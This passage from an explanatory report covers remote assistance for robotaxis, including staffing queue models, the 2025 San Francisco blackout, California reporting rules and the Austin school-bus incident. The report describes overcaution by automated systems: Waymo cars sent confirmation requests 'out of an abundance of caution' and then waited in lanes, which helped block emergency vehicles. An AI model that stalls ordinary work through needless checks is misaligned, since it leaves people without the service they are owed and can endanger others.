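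Outsiders also don't know whether the staff are busy half the time. They might be idle for most of a normal day so that they can handle a surge. Some of the 70 also deal with collisions and towing. The cars resolve most of their questions before an assistant answers, so they send more requests than assistants answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies declined to disclose their request rates.

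### When a request cannot wait

Erlang C assumes that a vehicle can wait until an assistant is free. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) consider automated cars merging onto a motorway, where waiting is dangerous. In their model, a remote supervisor takes control if the merging car and another car could both reach the merge point within five to eight seconds. They chose this window because people in one earlier experiment needed that long to take over safely.

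If every supervisor is busy, the car merges unsupervised. With *k* supervisors, the share of such merges is

> *P*(unsupervised) = (*A*ᵏ/*k*!) / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᵏ/*k*!)

With an average load of 0.63, three supervisors would miss 2.2% of the merges that need them, and eight would miss fewer than one in a million.

Cars can also reduce the need for supervision by communicating. A car at speed *v* that accelerates at *a* covers *vt* + ½*at*² in *t* seconds. At 30 m/s and 1 m/s², that is 198 m in six seconds, so a human-driven car anywhere in the last 198 m before the merge point could reach it in that time and triggers supervision. If the car on the motorway is automated and shares its planned path, only the stretch of road it will occupy matters, and that is little longer than the car. If it also makes room, it may not trigger supervision. With such cooperation, the number of supervisors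 per automated car falls as automated cars become more common.

The 2024 study tested this on simulated traffic at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties, based on vehicle counts from one Wednesday in 2018. Remote supervision required over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car. The system became more reliable when cars cooperated by changing lanes to open a gap when they could. The average improvement was 3.67 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4,700.

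"Reliable" here means that a supervisor is free, not that the merge is safe. The supervisor would have to start driving remotely with only a few seconds' notice. The simulation also covered an ordinary day, without an event that makes thousands of cars need help at once.

### Which vehicle should get help first?

When all the assistants are busy, the order in which they take requests matters. Suppose a parked car has a question that takes five minutes to answer, and a car blocking an ambulance has one that takes 30 seconds. If a single assistant helps the parked car first, the ambulance waits more than five minutes. Helping the blocking car first makes the parked car wait 30 seconds.

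Fleet-DAgger, which Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends their earlier robot-gated training methods to fleets with more robots than people. It ranks robots by whether they have violated a constraint, how uncertain their policy is and how likely they are to fail, then assigns people to those at the top. In simulations with 100 robots, its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of other ways of assigning people. Hickert and colleagues describe earlier work by Swamy and colleagues that helps an operator choose which robot most needs remote control.

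A novelty score alone would be a poor way to decide which road vehicle gets help first. A car facing a strange sculpture in an empty car park might have the highest score in the fleet, while a car delaying a fire engine has a much lower one.

### When requests arrive together

The staffing formulas above assume that requests arrive independently. But the cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so a flood or a power cut can make hundreds of them request help within minutes. If a novelty gate triggers the requests, one unfamiliar event may push every nearby car's novelty score over the threshold.

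Grouped requests need more staff even if the average load stays the same. If requests arrive in groups of *b* and service times follow the usual exponential model, the number of staff needed at any moment has a standard deviation of

> √[ *A* · (*b* + 1)/2 ]

With an average load of 35, the standard deviation is 5.9 when requests arrive singly and 19 when they arrive in groups of 20. To staff two standard deviations above the average load, a centre needs 47 people in the first case and 73 in the second.

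In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) developed methods for staffing a remote centre when requests for help arrive in groups. When a car approaches something uncertain, a computer simulates several possible futures and a different person advises on each, so a single car creates a group of requests. The researchers found that a remote centre would still be much more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

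No company could afford enough remote operators to handle an event that stops every car in a city. Goodall estimates that about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, nearly eight times the 19,072 operators estimated for the whole country.

As an invented example of a smaller surge, suppose 600 robotaxis are driving through a blackout and 35 assistants are available to help them. Each car reaches a dark traffic light every two minutes and requests confirmation at one in five, so it sends a request every ten minutes. Each answer takes one minute. At first the cars send 60 requests a minute, and the assistants can answer only 35.

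The backlog eventually levels off because a stopped car sends no new requests. It stops growing when 350 cars are driving, since they send 35 requests a minute, as many as the assistants can answer. The other 250 cars are stopped, each for about seven minutes on average (250/35). The backlog would come close to 250 cars within half an hour.

| Change | Cars stopped at a time | Average stop |
|---|---|---|
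| None | 250 | 7 min |
| Each answer takes 90 seconds | 367 | 16 min |
| 10 more assistants | 150 | 3 min |
| 20 more assistants | 55 | 1 min |
| Cars ask half as often | 29 | 1 min |
| Half the cars leave the area | 27 | 1 min |

The stops include the time an assistant spends answering. If each answer takes 50% longer, the average stop more than doubles. Answers might well slow down in a crisis, because the scenes are harder to judge and staff may have to switch between vehicles. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study in which one operator handles simultaneous requests from several vehicles at roadworks, notes that this switching itself hampers the operator.

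### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive, the utility, PG&E, said the major outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their normal level and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. The sun sets at about that time in San Francisco in late December, though Waymo does not say whether darkness contributed.

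At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or recall them to the depot. It had begun returning cars at about 3 pm because of power cuts at its own facilities. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. At a regulatory conference in January, the company would not disclose how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the figures three weeks later.

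Reports disagree about whether those figures count vehicles or stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages. Waymo's filing shows that the figures count stops. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and together made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two each.

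The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo cautions that its count includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic. At most about 23% of the 7,000 crossings involved a long stop, assuming every stop happened at a different dark signal. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. Staff, tow trucks or emergency crews had to move the remaining vehicles, a little over 60.

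According to SFCTA, at least three stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* therefore considers whether the cars had lost contact with their assistants or had rejected their advice. Waymo itself blames the backlog. Smith also suggests that poor queue management could make delays spiral, and points to images of robotaxis blocking one another. In such a jam, helping the car at the back first achieves nothing, because the cars ahead still block it.

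### Too much caution or too few people?

Waymo attributes the backlog mainly to unnecessary confirmation requests. It introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars that receive this information no longer need to request confirmation at dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when requests suddenly increase. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the decision to suspend service, which is longer than the backlog in the hypothetical example above takes to form.

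Others see a failure to prepare. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote assistance. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and how it prioritised problems, but could not say how many people it had added.

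For another blackout, the software change is probably the better remedy. In the invented example, halving the number of questions reduces stops more than hiring 20 people does. But engineers can only make such a change for events they have already thought of. After an earthquake, the cars might send questions about rubble, leaning poles or crowds in the road. No earlier update would have removed the unnecessary questions, and some of them might be necessary.

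A company can also limit the number of cars. Zoox, a robotaxi company, watches how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, makes fewer vehicles available, calls in more staff or transfers requests to another centre. This helps when a surge builds slowly, but in a sudden surge the cars are already on the road and need somewhere to go.

### Is waiting in a lane safe enough?

A long queue for remote assistance does much less harm if the cars wait at the kerb. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's lorries, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

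Smith argues that a car counts as Level 4 if, while it waits, it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop. If it pauses in a busy lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. Smith has pushed for four years for the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

The case for waiting in the lane is that a stationary car is less likely to hit anyone than one that crosses a junction it has misunderstood. Definitions of the minimal risk condition also allow a stop in the current lane, but they cover only the risk to one vehicle and those around it. A two-minute wait at a junction is a nuisance when one car does it, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block roads that ambulances need.

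Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection to the assistants. In the blackout, many apparently had a working connection but got no answer, and stayed where they were. If the cars treated a long wait for an answer like a lost connection, they could look for a place to pull over then too, although a car in the middle of a jammed junction may be unable to reach the kerb.

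### Thirty seconds to answer the phone

AB 1777, a 2024 California law, gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED. The time limit does not cover requests from the cars.

The queueing model shows how many people such a line needs. If calls last *s* on average, the share of callers who wait longer than *t* is

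> *P*(wait) · exp(−(*N* − *A*) · *t*/*s*)

Suppose 20 calls an hour come in during an emergency and each lasts six minutes, which keeps two assistants busy on average. With three assistants on duty, 41% of callers would wait more than 30 seconds, compared with about 1% with six. If the number of calls tripled, there would be enough work to fill all six assistants' time, and they could no longer keep up.

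Waymo asked the state regulator not to set a response time for passengers' calls, because staffing needs change as a fleet grows and its cars learn to handle more situations alone. It proposed that companies instead describe their expected response times in their safety plans.

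## What do the records of deployed vehicles show?

Much of what the public knows about handovers in real traffic comes from California. From 2014 to 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars on California roads to report every "disengagement", roughly each time a car had to leave autonomous mode for safety reasons.

### What counted as a disengagement

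According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, a disengagement happened when the technology failed or when the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. For a car without a driver, it happened when safety required switching the automation off. California's old rule (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*) required companies to report whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated each disengagement.

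In practice, test drivers made most of these judgements in a second or two, and companies did their own reporting. One company might tell its drivers to take over whenever they felt uneasy, while another might tell them to wait until a crash looked likely.

The number of test miles changed a lot from year to year.

| Twelve months to November | Test miles | Miles without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.07 million | 3.27 million |
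| 2024 | 4.50 million | 0.55 million |
| 2025 | over 9 million | 4.19 million |

The 2023 figures come from The Robot Report and the 2024 figures from the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Part of the 2024 drop probably came from Cruise, which lost its driverless permits in October 2023.

Commercial services run under a separate deployment permit, and the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) confirms that they did not have to report disengagements. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the Assembly paper. That is nearly three times the combined test miles of all companies in the table, so the disengagement reports left out most of the driving.

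### Is Zoox three times better than Waymo?

*New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, compares three companies using the data for 2025.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

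The group concludes that Nuro is not ready to carry passengers. By the same reasoning, Zoox's software would be three times as good as Waymo's. With only 20 events, Zoox's true figure could be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per event, but chance doesn't explain the gap, because even the low end is twice Waymo's figure.

Differences in how the companies test could explain it. They choose their own routes, speeds and hours, and train their own drivers. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which could mean that its software got worse, it moved to harder streets or its drivers became more careful. The DMV warns that it did not design the reports to compare companies.

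Disengagement counts alone can't show how well a gate decides when to hand over control. Suppose a company reports 100 disengagements, 60 by the software and 40 by test drivers. Nobody knows in how many of the 60 cases the car would have driven on safely. The other 40 might be failures that the software missed, or the drivers might have been cautious. To compute a detection rate or a false alarm rate, someone would have to determine which disengagements were necessary and also count the ordinary stretches of driving in which no alarm was needed.

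### The rules since April 2026

The DMV dropped disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it explains that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters on the draft rules had also complained about the work involved. Companies must now report:

- **System failures**, when a malfunction stops the automation from driving reliably and a test driver has to take over.
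- **Immobilisations**, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue and needs someone to collect it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking** during tests, when a car slows by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher.
- **Miles and crashes**, now for commercial services as well as tests.

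An immobilisation report has to include how long the car was stopped, what the company tried before sending someone, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. These details are much more useful to a fire department than a disengagement count. But a car that requests advice, waits five minutes and drives on does not count as immobilised. In the San Francisco blackout, only about 60 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops would have counted.

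The form for system failures, the California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, has nine categories of cause, such as software, weather, construction and loss of communication. It has no field for a novelty score, a threshold or a false alarm. The braking reports come closest to recording false alarms, because companies must name the type of object that the car's system identified as the reason for braking. These reports would include both needless hard braking, such as for a plastic bag, and justified hard braking, such as for a child.

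### What seven companies told a senator

Federal law doesn't require companies to report requests for remote help. The best public source on them is Senator Markey's February 2026 inquiry. He asked seven companies 14 questions each, but none disclosed how often its vehicles request help.

That rate would show how much the cars rely on people, but it would not measure a gate's accuracy, because it depends on the policy as well as the gate.

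Most of the companies did answer a question about delays. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey lists these one-way figures, in milliseconds:

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, car to assistant | 300 | – |
| Motional, assistant to car | 80 | – |
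| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | no answer | no answer |

Markey's staff cite research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous. No study or federal standard sets a maximum delay for remote advice, which is less sensitive to delay.

All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that "the robotaxi would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", even if the assistant's view was out of date. Three weeks before Markey sent his letters, a Waymo car had acted on an assistant's wrong answer and driven past a school bus.

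### "No"

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

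Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car went by, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. Another car followed it, and nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped, sent a question and waited for an answer, as a car with a good gate should. Standing still was already the right action, so sending the question made the outcome worse. It is unknown whether a novelty score triggered the question.

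The NTSB has not determined why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office wonders whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw old images. A missing US licence is unlikely, because Waymo accepts foreign licences only for its staff abroad and this assistant worked in Michigan. A frozen picture might explain the answer, but a normal video delay would not, because the stop arms stayed out the whole time.

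One remedy is to let the car proceed only when its own software and the assistant both judge that the way is clear. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars are unsure about 1,000 buses with active signals. The software alone would wrongly drive on in 20 cases, and assistants would wrongly answer "No" in 10. A car that always obeys the assistant would make 10 mistakes. If both have to agree and their errors are independent, the expected number drops to 0.2. The errors probably aren't independent, because both rely on the same cameras, and low sun can obscure the signals for both. The cars would also wait longer, because either the software or the assistant could stop them unnecessarily.

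### A software error with the same result

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months by then, for a different reason. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened its first inquiry on 17 October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while pupils were getting off.

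Waymo explained the cause in the NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to make room.

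Waymo's explanation doesn't mention the car asking a human assistant a question. School buses are common on American streets, and the car was already yielding to this one when a later step in its reasoning went wrong, so a novelty score based on camera images might well have stayed low.

Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to stop them from illegally passing school buses. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin school district counted 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had issued an update, and asked the company to keep its cars off the roads at school times. On 24 November Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service and announced the recall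 instead, maintaining that its fixes were sufficient.

NHTSA took up Waymo's school bus violations again on 6 November 2026, opening a "recall query" that covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The agency is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

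This may mean that the fix failed. But the Austin incident on 12 January also came after the update, and no change to how the software reasons about blocking a bus could have prevented a wrong answer from an assistant in Michigan. The public figures don't separate passes that followed an assistant's answer from those in which the car decided alone. If most followed an assistant's answer, Waymo would need to train its staff better or check their answers more strictly. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes, but it had reached no conclusion by mid-November, when the NTSB was also still investigating.

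### When pulling over does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet.

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but this car should have stayed where it was because someone was under it. A fallback can make that choice only if it has that information. A better novelty score would not have helped if it only started the same manoeuvre sooner.

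The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again, and its owner, General Motors, later ended the service. Under California's new rules, manufacturers must describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition and what the cars do if they can't.

Unnecessary braking can also cause harm. NHTSA investigated Cruise in 2023 after complaints that its cars braked hard for no good reason and other vehicles ran into them from behind. It closed the case in August 2024, after a software recall. The California Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. In some of those crashes, the automated car surely had good reason to brake and the driver behind it was following too closely.

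### Two and a half seconds

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. NHTSA found that the crash happened within 2.5 seconds of the automated system shutting itself down.

The cause was a rounding error. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so two calculations of the same position can differ slightly in the last digits. This harmless difference could make one of the car's diagnostic checks wrongly report that the car was out of position. The system then switched off, and the car continued into the divider.

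This was a false alarm, which is usually only a nuisance, but it led to a crash because nothing was ready to take over. The average driver takes longer than 2.5 seconds to respond to a takeover request, so a person who had been looking away would probably have responded too late. A simple fallback controller that kept the car in its lane and braked might have prevented the crash, if it did not depend on the same faulty check.

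The DMV suspended Pony.ai's permission to test and later reinstated it on the condition that a safety driver was on board. The company recalled three vehicles, and NHTSA was satisfied with its correction to the code.

### Driving into roadworks

A more recent case may involve unfamiliar scenes more directly. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The DMV called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other cities too.

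Roadworks vary a lot, with cones, temporary lines and workers in places where the map shows open road, so a novelty gate should have a chance of detecting them. To judge whether a gate failed at roadworks, regulators would need to know for each incident whether the car detected anything unusual, whether it requested help and what answer it received. A more sensitive gate would not have helped in incidents like the one in Austin, where the car requested help and received bad advice.

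### Why crash rates don't settle it

Companies usually answer doubts about such incidents by citing their crash rates. When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it said its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a claim repeated in techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Federal crash reports are also fairly reassuring. By June 2026, companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, seven of them serious, and two deaths. They had reported 927 crashes of all kinds in the previous 12 months.

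The federal counts include crashes that other drivers caused, and they come without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo does compare crash rates, but the difference it reports depends on which human drivers and roads it chose as the benchmark.

Even a fair crash rate measures the whole system: the policy, the sensors, the brakes, the choice of streets, the remote staff and the gate. Suppose one fleet's policy would cause ten crashes per million miles without a gate, and its gate prevents eight of them. A second fleet's policy would cause two, and its gate prevents none. Both fleets have two crashes per million miles, even though the first gate catches 80% of the crashes its policy would cause and the second catches none.

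Some crashes happen too quickly for a remote assistant to help. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The outcome of the crash depended on the car's speed and how soon it braked.

Conversely, a handover can go badly wrong without affecting the crash rate. The car in Austin passed children boarding a bus because of a wrong answer, but it hit no one.

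A company can estimate what its gate contributes by replaying recorded scenes in a simulator with the gate on and off, though the results depend on the simulator's accuracy. This is more practical than running half the fleet without a gate and comparing crashes, which would raise ethical objections and take far too long for the worst outcomes. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death.

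### What companies would have to publish

The public records contain crashes, citations, long stops and a few investigated mistakes. They don't show how often a car asked for help it didn't need, how often it failed to ask when it should have, or what triggered each request. For every request, a useful record would have to include:

1. the trigger, with the score and the threshold if there was one;
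2. what the car would have done without an answer;
3. the assistant's answer and how long it took;
4. what the car then did, and whether it was right.

The second item would help separate needless requests from necessary ones. Waymo should have plenty of data for it, because its cars resolve most of the situations that prompt a request before an assistant replies.

A log of requests is still only half of what is needed, because it contains no missed failures. Those have to come from a random sample of driving in which the car did not ask. Suppose a fleet records 100,000 one-minute clips, and the car asks for help in 2,000 of them. Reviewers go through all 2,000 and decide that the car needed help in 300. They also check 1,000 of the other 98,000 clips and find two in which it should have asked. Scaled up, that makes about 196 missed failures:

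> detection rate = 300 / (300 + 196) ≈ 60%
>
> false alarm rate = 1,700 / (100,000 − 496) ≈ 1.7%

The false alarm rate is fairly reliable, but the detection rate depends on two clips. Allowing for chance, the detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. If the reviewers checked 20,000 clips and found 40 missed failures, the estimate would be the same, but the range would narrow to between 53% and 68%. Watching all of those clips and the 2,000 requests once would take one person about 370 hours, or roughly nine weeks of work.
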